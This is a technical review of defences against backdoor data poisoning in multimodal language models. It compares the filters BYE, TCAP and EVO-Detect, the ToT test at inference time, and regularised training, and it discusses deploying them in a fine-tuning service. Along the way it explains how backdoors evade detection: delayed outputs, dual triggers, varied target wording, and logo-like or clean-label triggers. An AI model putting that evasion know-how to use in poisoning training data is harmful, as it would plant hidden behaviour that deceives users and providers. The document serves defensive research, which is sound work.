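EVO-Detect hardly works with only one output token. Its performance levels off at five, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a longer window starts to pick up the normal variation between answers.

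The EVO-Detect paper concludes that attention at the first output token is too little evidence on its own. That is right for the paper's own measures, but it doesn't follow for first-token attention in general, since Liu and colleagues report F1 scores above 80% with TCAP for every image trigger they tried, using only that token. The results may differ because the two filters measure attention in different places. TCAP relies on a few individual heads and did far worse when it averaged them. EVO-Detect averages the heads of the last layer, where Song and Yoo found that attention stays on nearly the same regions whatever the question is.

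Answer length is another possible reason for the improvement. In the version of ScienceQA that Rong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use, a normal answer is one letter, so the model finishes by the second token, whereas "Backdoor Attack!" takes several. If Huang and colleagues used the same format and a similar target (they specify neither), a five-token window could partly be detecting unusually long answers. Length can't be the only reason, because the filter also works on captions, where normal answers are much longer than five tokens. As with TCAP, a useful test would be an attack that makes the model output a different option letter.

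A second experiment took the filter apart:

| Version | Patch: F1 | Text: F1 | Dual: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, one token | 0% | 0% | 11.4% |
| Probabilities only, one token | 29.8% | 18.9% | 16.1% |
| Attention only, five tokens | 49.8% | 42.0% | 35.1% |
| Probabilities only, five tokens | 55.0% | 37.3% | 32.0% |
| Both, without the pools | 80.6% | 69.3% | 54.6% |
| Full method | 90.9% | 92.4% | 83.3% |

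The branches are about equally useful alone and much better together, so they evidently catch different samples. The comparison with clean and control samples adds 10 points for the patch and almost 29 for the dual trigger. A good part of EVO-Detect's accuracy therefore depends on these samples, which the other two filters don't require.

The full method appears in both tables, and its scores give an idea of how much results vary between runs. For the image trigger, F1 is 96.6% in one table and 90.9% in the other. For the text trigger, it is 87.3% and 92.4%. A difference of about five points between filters is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

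### Outputs that start late

Attackers can try to evade a filter that checks only the first five output tokens by delaying their text until after them. Huang and colleagues tested this with backdoors that let the model start its answer normally before it produces the attacker's text. Against text triggers, a longer window kept detection about as good as before. Delayed dual triggers were more of a problem, because with the standard window a substantial minority of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's output after filtering. A longer window removed most of these, but detection remained less accurate than for dual triggers without a delay.

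An attacker may naturally want the backdoor's output to appear late, for example to add an advertisement to a normal answer. Huang and colleagues recommend a longer or sliding window when the stakes are high, but an attacker can delay the output past any window of fixed length. Because the training file contains the complete answers, the provider could take the measurements along each whole answer and compare the later tokens as well. This would take more computation, and the experiments don't cover it.

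### Where the three papers disagree

The re-tests of BYE and TCAP are difficult to reconcile with earlier results. The clearest case is the patch trigger on InternVL2.5 and ScienceQA, which all three groups used:

| | Rong and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYE: F1 | 95.1% | 97.9% | Not given |
| BYE: CP / ASR after retraining | 92.1 / 9.0% | Not given | 55.6 / 83.5% |
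| TCAP: F1 | Not tested | 100% | Not given |
| TCAP: CP / ASR after retraining | Not tested | Not given | 85.0 / 26.4% |
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 10% | Not given |
| Passes over the training data | 3 | 5 | Not given |
| Test questions | 2,017 | 2,017 | Not given |

With BYE, the backdoor survived and the model lost a third of its accuracy. If BYE had found the poisoned samples as reliably as in the first two columns, the backdoor should have almost vanished. TCAP did better, but its F1 of 100% means it removed every poisoned sample, so a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data would have had no backdoor to learn.

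The same pattern appears in other cases. For patches on Qwen3-VL, Liu and colleagues found that BYE missed only about one poisoned sample, though it discarded most of the good data, but Huang and colleagues report that the backdoor still worked 41.8% of the time. For WaNet on InternVL2.5, TCAP missed about four of 620 poisoned samples in its own paper, but the backdoor still worked on 58.3% of triggered inputs in the re-test.

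The scores from Huang and colleagues may come from small test sets. The other two papers use 2,017 ScienceQA test questions, but many of these scores are rounder than a set that size would be likely to produce. Of ZIP's 12 accuracy figures, 11 are 80.0%, 88.9% or 90.0%, and 88.9% is eight ninths. The success rates of SentiNet, BYE and TCAP against Blend and WaNet on Qwen3-VL are 23.3%, 52.2%, 45.6%, 30.0%, 56.7% and 81.1%. All six match a whole number out of 90, which only about one in eleven possible scores does. Ten of EVO-Detect's 12 success rates are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test inputs. Other scores fit none of these sizes, so the number of inputs may have varied between tests.

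With 100 inputs, an observed success rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%. An accuracy of eight out of nine would be compatible with almost any true rate above 52%. Sampling error on this scale could explain the smaller differences in the results, but not the difference between a rate near 9% and one of 83.5%, unless the test had only a handful of inputs.

A basic flaw in BYE isn't a good explanation for the InternVL2.5 result either, because Liu and colleagues had every reason to find one and still got a slightly higher F1 than its inventors. Two groups against one suggests that something in the latest set-up is different. Several possibilities remain open:

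- **The poisoning rate.** BYE and TCAP both look for a separate group of poisoned samples, and neither paper tests its filter below 5%. A lower rate could hurt both.
- **The number of samples audited.** BYE and TCAP infer what is normal from the suspect dataset, so they need a lot of it. EVO-Detect compares each sample with fixed pools and could manage with a small dataset.
- **The common protocol.** Huang and colleagues gave all the filters the same retraining procedure, in which each removes samples above a threshold or up to a set budget. BYE removes samples with *low* entropy and has no budget. If the conversion left the scores the wrong way round, BYE would have discarded clean samples and kept poisoned ones, and both accuracy and security would have suffered, as they did on InternVL2.5.
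- **Training and triggers.** Undefended accuracy on InternVL2.5 is 87% to 89% here, compared with 91.5% for Rong and colleagues and 96.9% for Liu and colleagues. The models evidently differ in their training or face different test questions, and the patches may differ in size and contrast.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the tests. TCAP's F1 score for detecting HiddenKiller's poisoned samples was 99.9% in its own paper and 4.2% in the re-test. Both tests used Qwen3-VL, but the paper used PhD, which has yes-or-no questions, and the re-test used ScienceQA. ScienceQA questions come with answer options and vary much more in length, which changes the instructions' share of attention even without a trigger. HiddenKiller's trigger is a change in sentence structure, and its effect on attention could easily get lost in that variation.

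Each paper links to a code repository, so an outsider could run the three filters on one poisoned copy of ScienceQA, with the full test set and the same starting model. Precision and recall would be the most useful figures to publish, because they would show directly whether BYE had removed the wrong group or too few samples. A success rate measured after retraining can't show that directly. EVO-Detect also needs independent testing, since its results so far come only from the group that built it.

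## Running a filter in a fine-tuning service

Suppose that the manufacturer from the earlier example uploads 10,000 photographs of machine parts, and the provider wants to screen them with one of the three filters. The published procedure is to train, score, remove and retrain. A service would also want a human check and a test before release:

1. The provider fine-tunes a trial model on the whole upload and keeps it to itself.
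2. The filter uses the trial model to score the samples and flags the suspicious ones.
3. Someone looks at the flagged samples, or at a random selection if there are too many.
4. The provider removes the flagged samples, deletes the trial model and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the rest.
5. It tests the new model before the customer can use it.

The provider can use the flagged samples in the release test. It doesn't know the trigger, but if the filter worked, most of the flagged photographs contain it, and the new model has never trained on them. If the model answers "no defect found" for flagged photographs that plainly show cracks, the backdoor has probably survived. The test won't reveal a backdoor if the filter flagged the wrong samples, because the model would answer those normally with or without one.

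### Time and computation

Huang and colleagues timed the filters on ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL. BYE and TCAP took 1.88 to 2.28 seconds per sample, and EVO-Detect took 3.96 to 4.16 seconds. At those speeds, processing 10,000 samples one at a time would take 5 to 6.5 hours with BYE or TCAP and 11 to 12 hours with EVO-Detect. The provider can process samples in parallel, so eight processors would cut EVO-Detect's time to about an hour and a half.

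The timings probably come from a small or compressed version of the model, because peak memory was 4.0 to 6.7 GiB. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model alone take about 15 GiB at the usual 16-bit precision. A larger model would take longer per sample.

The second training probably needs more computation than the scoring. As a rule of thumb, training on a sample takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, or somewhat less with LoRA. The BYE experiments trained for three passes over the data, which is equivalent to about nine runs per sample, while BYE needs only one run to score a sample. Screening therefore roughly doubles the computation for a fine-tuning job.

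Both filters need little storage. For each sample, BYE stores one entropy value per layer, and TCAP stores one share for each head in the last eight layers. For 10,000 samples and a model with 32 heads per layer, TCAP's values take up about 10 MB.

If the filter finds nothing, a provider could skip the second training run and release the trial model. This would keep the added computation low for honest customers, but only if the filter rarely raises false alarms. It would also leave no protection if the filter missed the poison.

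### How many samples BYE misses and loses

The precision and recall that Rong and colleagues report for BYE translate into these counts, out of 622 poisoned samples in ScienceQA and 1,000 in each of the other datasets:

| Model and dataset | Poisoned samples caught | Poisoned samples left | Clean samples lost | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 589 | 33 | 7 | 0.05% |
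| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 864 | 136 | 1 | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 803 | 197 | 35 | 1.40% |
| LLaVA-1.5, RSVQA | 994 | 6 | 2 | 0% |
| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 609 | 13 | 50 | 8.97% |
| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 910 | 90 | 10 | 6.87% |
| InternVL2.5, Flickr30k | 820 | 180 | About 36 | 12.40% |
| InternVL2.5, RSVQA | 998 | 2 | 9 | 7.18% |

BYE never removes more than 1% of the clean samples, or 50 out of 5,000. A customer would hardly notice if the removed samples were spread evenly, but might if all 50 showed the same rare defect.

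The number of poisoned samples left after filtering does not reliably predict the attack success rate (ASR). On ScienceQA, 33 remain for LLaVA-1.5, and the attack works on one of the 2,017 test questions. For InternVL2.5, only 13 remain, but the attack works on 181. InternVL2.5's ASR is about 7% with either 2 or 90 poisoned samples left.

InternVL2.5 may have kept traces of the first training, and the samples that BYE misses may have little effect on a model. If so, an attacker's 197 most effective samples could do much more than the 197 that BYE missed on Flickr30k.

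A researcher could separate these explanations by training three fresh models on the clean part of ScienceQA. The first would get no poisoned samples, the second would also get the 33 that BYE missed, and the third would instead get 33 poisoned samples picked at random. The first model would show how often the attacker's phrase appears for other reasons. The difference between the other two would show whether the missed samples are unusually weak.

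### Datasets with little or no poison

These counts all come from datasets in which a tenth of the samples are poisoned, but attacks can work with far fewer. The next table shows what BYE would flag in a dataset of 10,000 samples if its error rates on ScienceQA stayed the same:

| Poisoned samples in the dataset | LLaVA-1.5: poisoned / clean flagged | LLaVA-1.5: precision | InternVL2.5: poisoned / clean flagged | InternVL2.5: precision |
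|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 947 / 11 | 99% | 979 / 80 | 92% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 / 12 | 88% | 98 / 88 | 53% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 / 12 | 43% | 10 / 89 | 10% |

Precision falls because there are fewer poisoned samples to find, while the number of false alarms barely changes. That alone would be manageable, since someone could check 21 flagged photographs in a few minutes.

However, the error rates would probably change, because BYE first has to identify the poisoned samples as a group. It always fits a mixture of two curves, and the fitting software places them where they maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curves describe the data.

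In the worked example for BYE, the clean entropies centre on 5.2 and the poisoned ones on 3.9. If 10 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, fitting a separate curve to them raises the log-likelihood by roughly 30. But if the clean entropies are slightly lopsided, with a skewness of 0.3 (a bell curve has 0), using both curves to fit them can raise the log-likelihood by up to about 75. The fit would then tend to miss the poisoned samples. With 100 poisoned samples, a separate curve for them would raise the log-likelihood by several hundred, and the fit would probably find them.

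Two curves fitted to a single lopsided group overlap heavily, so the layer would fail BYE's separation test and the provider would get the same result as for a clean dataset.

Liu and colleagues recognise that sparse poison often obscures the second peak, so TCAP allows more than two curves. EVO-Detect uses reference pools, so it doesn't need the poison to form a group. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, it would still flag about 100 of 10,000 clean samples to find 10 poisoned ones.

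Most uploads to a real service presumably contain no poison, but neither Rong and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report running their filters on an unpoisoned dataset. The TCAP results described earlier come from datasets with 5% to 20% poison.

When a filter flags whole datasets, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one uploaded dataset in 1,000 is poisoned, and the filter flags every poisoned dataset and 1% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 datasets, it would flag about 11, and about 10 of those would be clean.

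The real proportion could be worse. TCAP always selects ten attention heads, and a tenth of EVO-Detect's harmless controls exceed its cut-off. Both could flag some samples in almost every upload, so a provider would need a rule for when to act on a flag.

The provider can also test a filter on a particular upload by adding some samples with its own trigger before the trial training and checking whether the filter flags them. It can do this because it deletes the trial model anyway. The test would measure recall only for that kind of trigger, and the added samples could make it harder for BYE or TCAP to separate out the attacker's samples.

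### Logos, watermarks and other innocent marks

Some legitimate samples look much like poisoned ones. Suppose one of the manufacturer's suppliers prints its logo on every photograph and happens to deliver only good parts. All of its photographs then have a small fixed mark and the answer "no defect found", as poisoned photographs would. The model may learn to rely on the logo, and a filter that detects this would flag the supplier's photographs.

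Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the provider wants to prevent. Nobody attacked the dataset, but anyone who later puts the logo on a photograph of a cracked part could get the part through inspection. Removing the photographs would prevent that, but the customer would lose every example from this supplier. Cropping or covering the logo would be better, since the customer would keep the data and the model could not use the logo as a shortcut.

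A watermark that appears equally often on images of good and faulty parts is less of a concern. It doesn't help the model predict the answer, so fine-tuning is unlikely to teach the model to attend to it. The filter might still flag some of these images if the watermark attracts attention for other reasons, as attention sinks do.

Questions in clean samples can also be about a logo. If a few hundred samples contain questions about which company made a part, they could form a low-entropy group that BYE could mistake for the poisoned one.

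EVO-Detect's control pool is meant to prevent such mistakes, but Huang and colleagues don't report testing it with logos or watermarks, and Rong and colleagues don't report such a test for BYE. A provider could add ordinary images with logos to the controls. If that raised the baseline enough for the supplier's photographs to pass, poisoned images with a logo as the trigger might pass too. Jiang and colleagues used a logo trigger in one of their tests of PurMM.

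### Why every filter needs an assumption

The supplier's logo is an example of a more general problem. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature.

One objection to the common view of poisoned samples as outliers is that ordinary images don't follow a distribution with a known structure. The view comes from robust statistics, where most of the data does follow such a distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. Nobody can write down how photographs of machine parts, for example, are distributed, so there is no general standard for which photographs don't belong.

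They support the argument with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to another picture then tended to make the trained classifier label it "cat". The altered images are fairly realistic and their labels are correct, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them.

In the other example, adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball" because of the genuine photographs already in that class. An attacker could use this like a backdoor without poisoning any training data.

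The examples don't imply that filters can't work. They imply that a filter works only as long as its assumption holds, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by what they assume:

- Some assume that poisoned and clean samples separate in the network's internal activity. Attackers have already designed poison that doesn't.
- Others assume something about the trigger, such as a small size. A hat needn't satisfy this.
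- Another group assumes that training on the poison does nothing for accuracy on clean data. Correctly labelled poison can violate this.
- Certified defences assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, so that the model can ignore anything rare. Real tasks often depend on rare features.

BYE and TCAP belong to the group that relies on separation, and BYE also assumes a small trigger. EVO-Detect relies on a comparison with trusted data. More specifically, the three filters assume the following:

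| Filter | What has to be true | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| BYE | Poisoned samples form a group with unusually concentrated image attention | A global trigger, or a clean task about small details |
| TCAP | Poisoned samples are a minority with an unusual share of attention on the instructions in some deep heads | A minority of clean samples with long questions or large images |
| EVO-Detect | Poisoned samples differ more from trusted samples than harmless alterations do, within the first five tokens | A delayed output, or a reference pool unlike the customer's task |

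Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature φ as anything an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's expected score on the correct label for images with the feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. For a poisoned image, the "correct" label is the attacker's. The strength of the feature is

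s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example improves the model's performance on such images. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. A trigger has to be strong in this sense, because a few poisoned samples must teach the model to obey it.

They justify the assumption by arguing that if it were false, some other feature would make a more effective trigger, and a defence would have no reason to pick out the attacker's feature over that one.

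This is less convincing for a fine-tuning service, where the strongest feature may be what the customer wants the model to learn. If a few photographs are enough to teach the model to recognise a rare type of crack, a detector that removes the samples with the strongest feature could remove those photographs.

Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of compute. To illustrate the definition, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less compute, but even a few dozen extra fine-tuning runs would be a lot for a service that trains multimodal models.

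The argument omits that a provider has a base model that never saw the customer's data, and can ask where the samples came from. If the base model detects a crack in a photograph that is labeled "no defect found" in the training file, someone should look at the photograph. This comparison wouldn't catch the samples with hats, because their answers are correct.

### Checking answers while the model is in use

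A filter can miss poisoned samples, so a provider may also want a defence that works after release. PurMM and CleanSight use the model's attention to look for the trigger. Trap on Text (ToT), the random-word test that Rong and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, needs only the model's answers and their token probabilities.

To measure confidence, ToT calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities at each output token and averages it over the answer. If H(a) is the average for the original question and H(ã) the average for the random one, the input is suspicious when

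|H(a) − H(ã)| < τ

and the two answers share a phrase of at least L tokens. The random words normally make a clean model less certain, while a triggered model remains confident in the attacker's answer.

ToT works about as well on patch triggers as on Blend, leaving an ASR of at most 0.3% on ScienceQA and IconQA, and it barely changes accuracy on clean questions. In the same tests, DiffPure, another method that cleans images with a diffusion model, leaves the ASR between 77% and 99%, and ZIP and SampDetox leave it at 69% or higher.

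The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about false alarms on other tasks. The normal answer in both datasets is a single letter, while the attacker's answer is a whole sentence, "I can't answer this question." If L is 2 or more (Rong and colleagues don't give the value), two one-letter answers can't share a long enough phrase for ToT to flag them. For the same reason, ToT would miss an attack whose target answer was the letter C.

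Captions would be a harder test for ToT, whose experiments don't include any. Every Flickr30k sample in the BYE experiments has the same instruction, to describe the image in one sentence. A model fine-tuned on that task might write much the same caption if random words replaced the instruction, since the image determines the answer. ToT could then flag normal captions.

ToT can also miss triggers in the text. Replacing the question removes a text trigger, or the text half of a dual trigger, so the model goes back to a normal answer and the input looks clean. Rong and colleagues tested a patch combined with the word "banana" in the question, and ToT lowered the ASR from 32.0% to 4.5%. But the attack was already weak, and ToT could catch it only when the image alone still produced the attacker's answer. A dual trigger that works only when both parts are present, like the one Huang and colleagues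 used, should get past ToT.

Attackers can also vary the wording of the target answer so that the two outputs share fewer phrases. When Rong and colleagues tried this, 3.8% of patch attacks and 4.5% of Blend attacks still succeeded.

The method still works fairly well when less of the data is poisoned. With 1% of ScienceQA poisoned, or about 62 samples, the remaining ASR is 4.8% for the patch and 1.7% for Blend. Rong and colleagues don't report the ASR without ToT at this poisoning rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

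A provider runs a filter once per dataset, whereas ToT runs the model a second time on every request for as long as the service operates. For a model that answers millions of questions, these extra runs could take far more compute than screening its 10,000 training samples. Unlike a filter, ToT still works when the provider no longer has the model's training data.

### Training that weakens the backdoor

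A provider could also leave the poisoned samples in the data and try to stop the model from learning the trigger. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding three terms to the training loss.

For every training image, they make a second version in which they mask, scramble or replace a random patch covering 1% to 5% of the picture. The model processes both versions, and training minimises

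L = L_task + λ₁ L_patch + λ₂ L_cv + λ₃ L_ent

L_task is the ordinary loss, and the λ values set the weight of each added term. L_patch is the squared distance between the model's internal features for the two versions, so reducing it makes the features less sensitive to small regions. L_cv is the cosine similarity of the two sets of output probabilities, so reducing it pushes the outputs apart. L_ent penalises outputs whose entropy falls below a minimum, to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

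The penalty pushes the outputs apart because a triggered model gives the same fixed answer to both versions. Fang and colleagues expect clean outputs to vary more, so that the penalty mostly affects poisoned samples, but this is questionable. A model that is sure the answer to a map question is C should stay sure when a small patch elsewhere on the map changes. The similarity is then close to 1 even without a backdoor, and the penalty works against a correct answer.

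They tested the method with 5% of the training data poisoned on three older multimodal models, OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2. An attack counted as successful if the word "banana" appeared in the caption. These are the results for OpenFlamingo on COCO:

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with regularised training |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| Blend | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| LowFrequency (faint, coarse wave patterns) | 98.9% | 38.7% |
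| WaNet | 96.7% | 45.8% |
| InputAware (a different trigger for each image) | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| DualKey (image and text) | 98.9% | 30.7% |

Across all the models and datasets, the remaining ASR is between 27% and 61%. This is a large reduction, but an attacker still has a good chance of success on each attempt. Fang and colleagues conclude that the method works at very low poisoning rates, although they report results only for 5%.

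Clean models also get worse. In the comparison without an attack, OpenFlamingo's caption score falls from 98.9 to 89.4 on COCO and from 86.6 to 78.5 on Flickr30k. BYE lowers Flickr30k caption scores by at most 1.4 points, though it was tested on different models.

The caption scores under attack are harder to interpret. A normal backdoor leaves clean performance almost intact, but the patch attack without a defence lowers OpenFlamingo's COCO score to 1.5. Either the attack ruined the model, or Fang and colleagues scored captions of triggered images. With the defence, the score rises only to 45.5, less than half the clean model's score.

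Regularised training processes two versions of every image, which roughly doubles the training computation, so it takes about as much computation as training, filtering and retraining. It doesn't require anyone to identify the poisoned samples, so it could still reduce the effect of poison that a filter has missed. A provider could use it for the retraining step, but the combination would take about three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and Fang and colleagues didn't test it.
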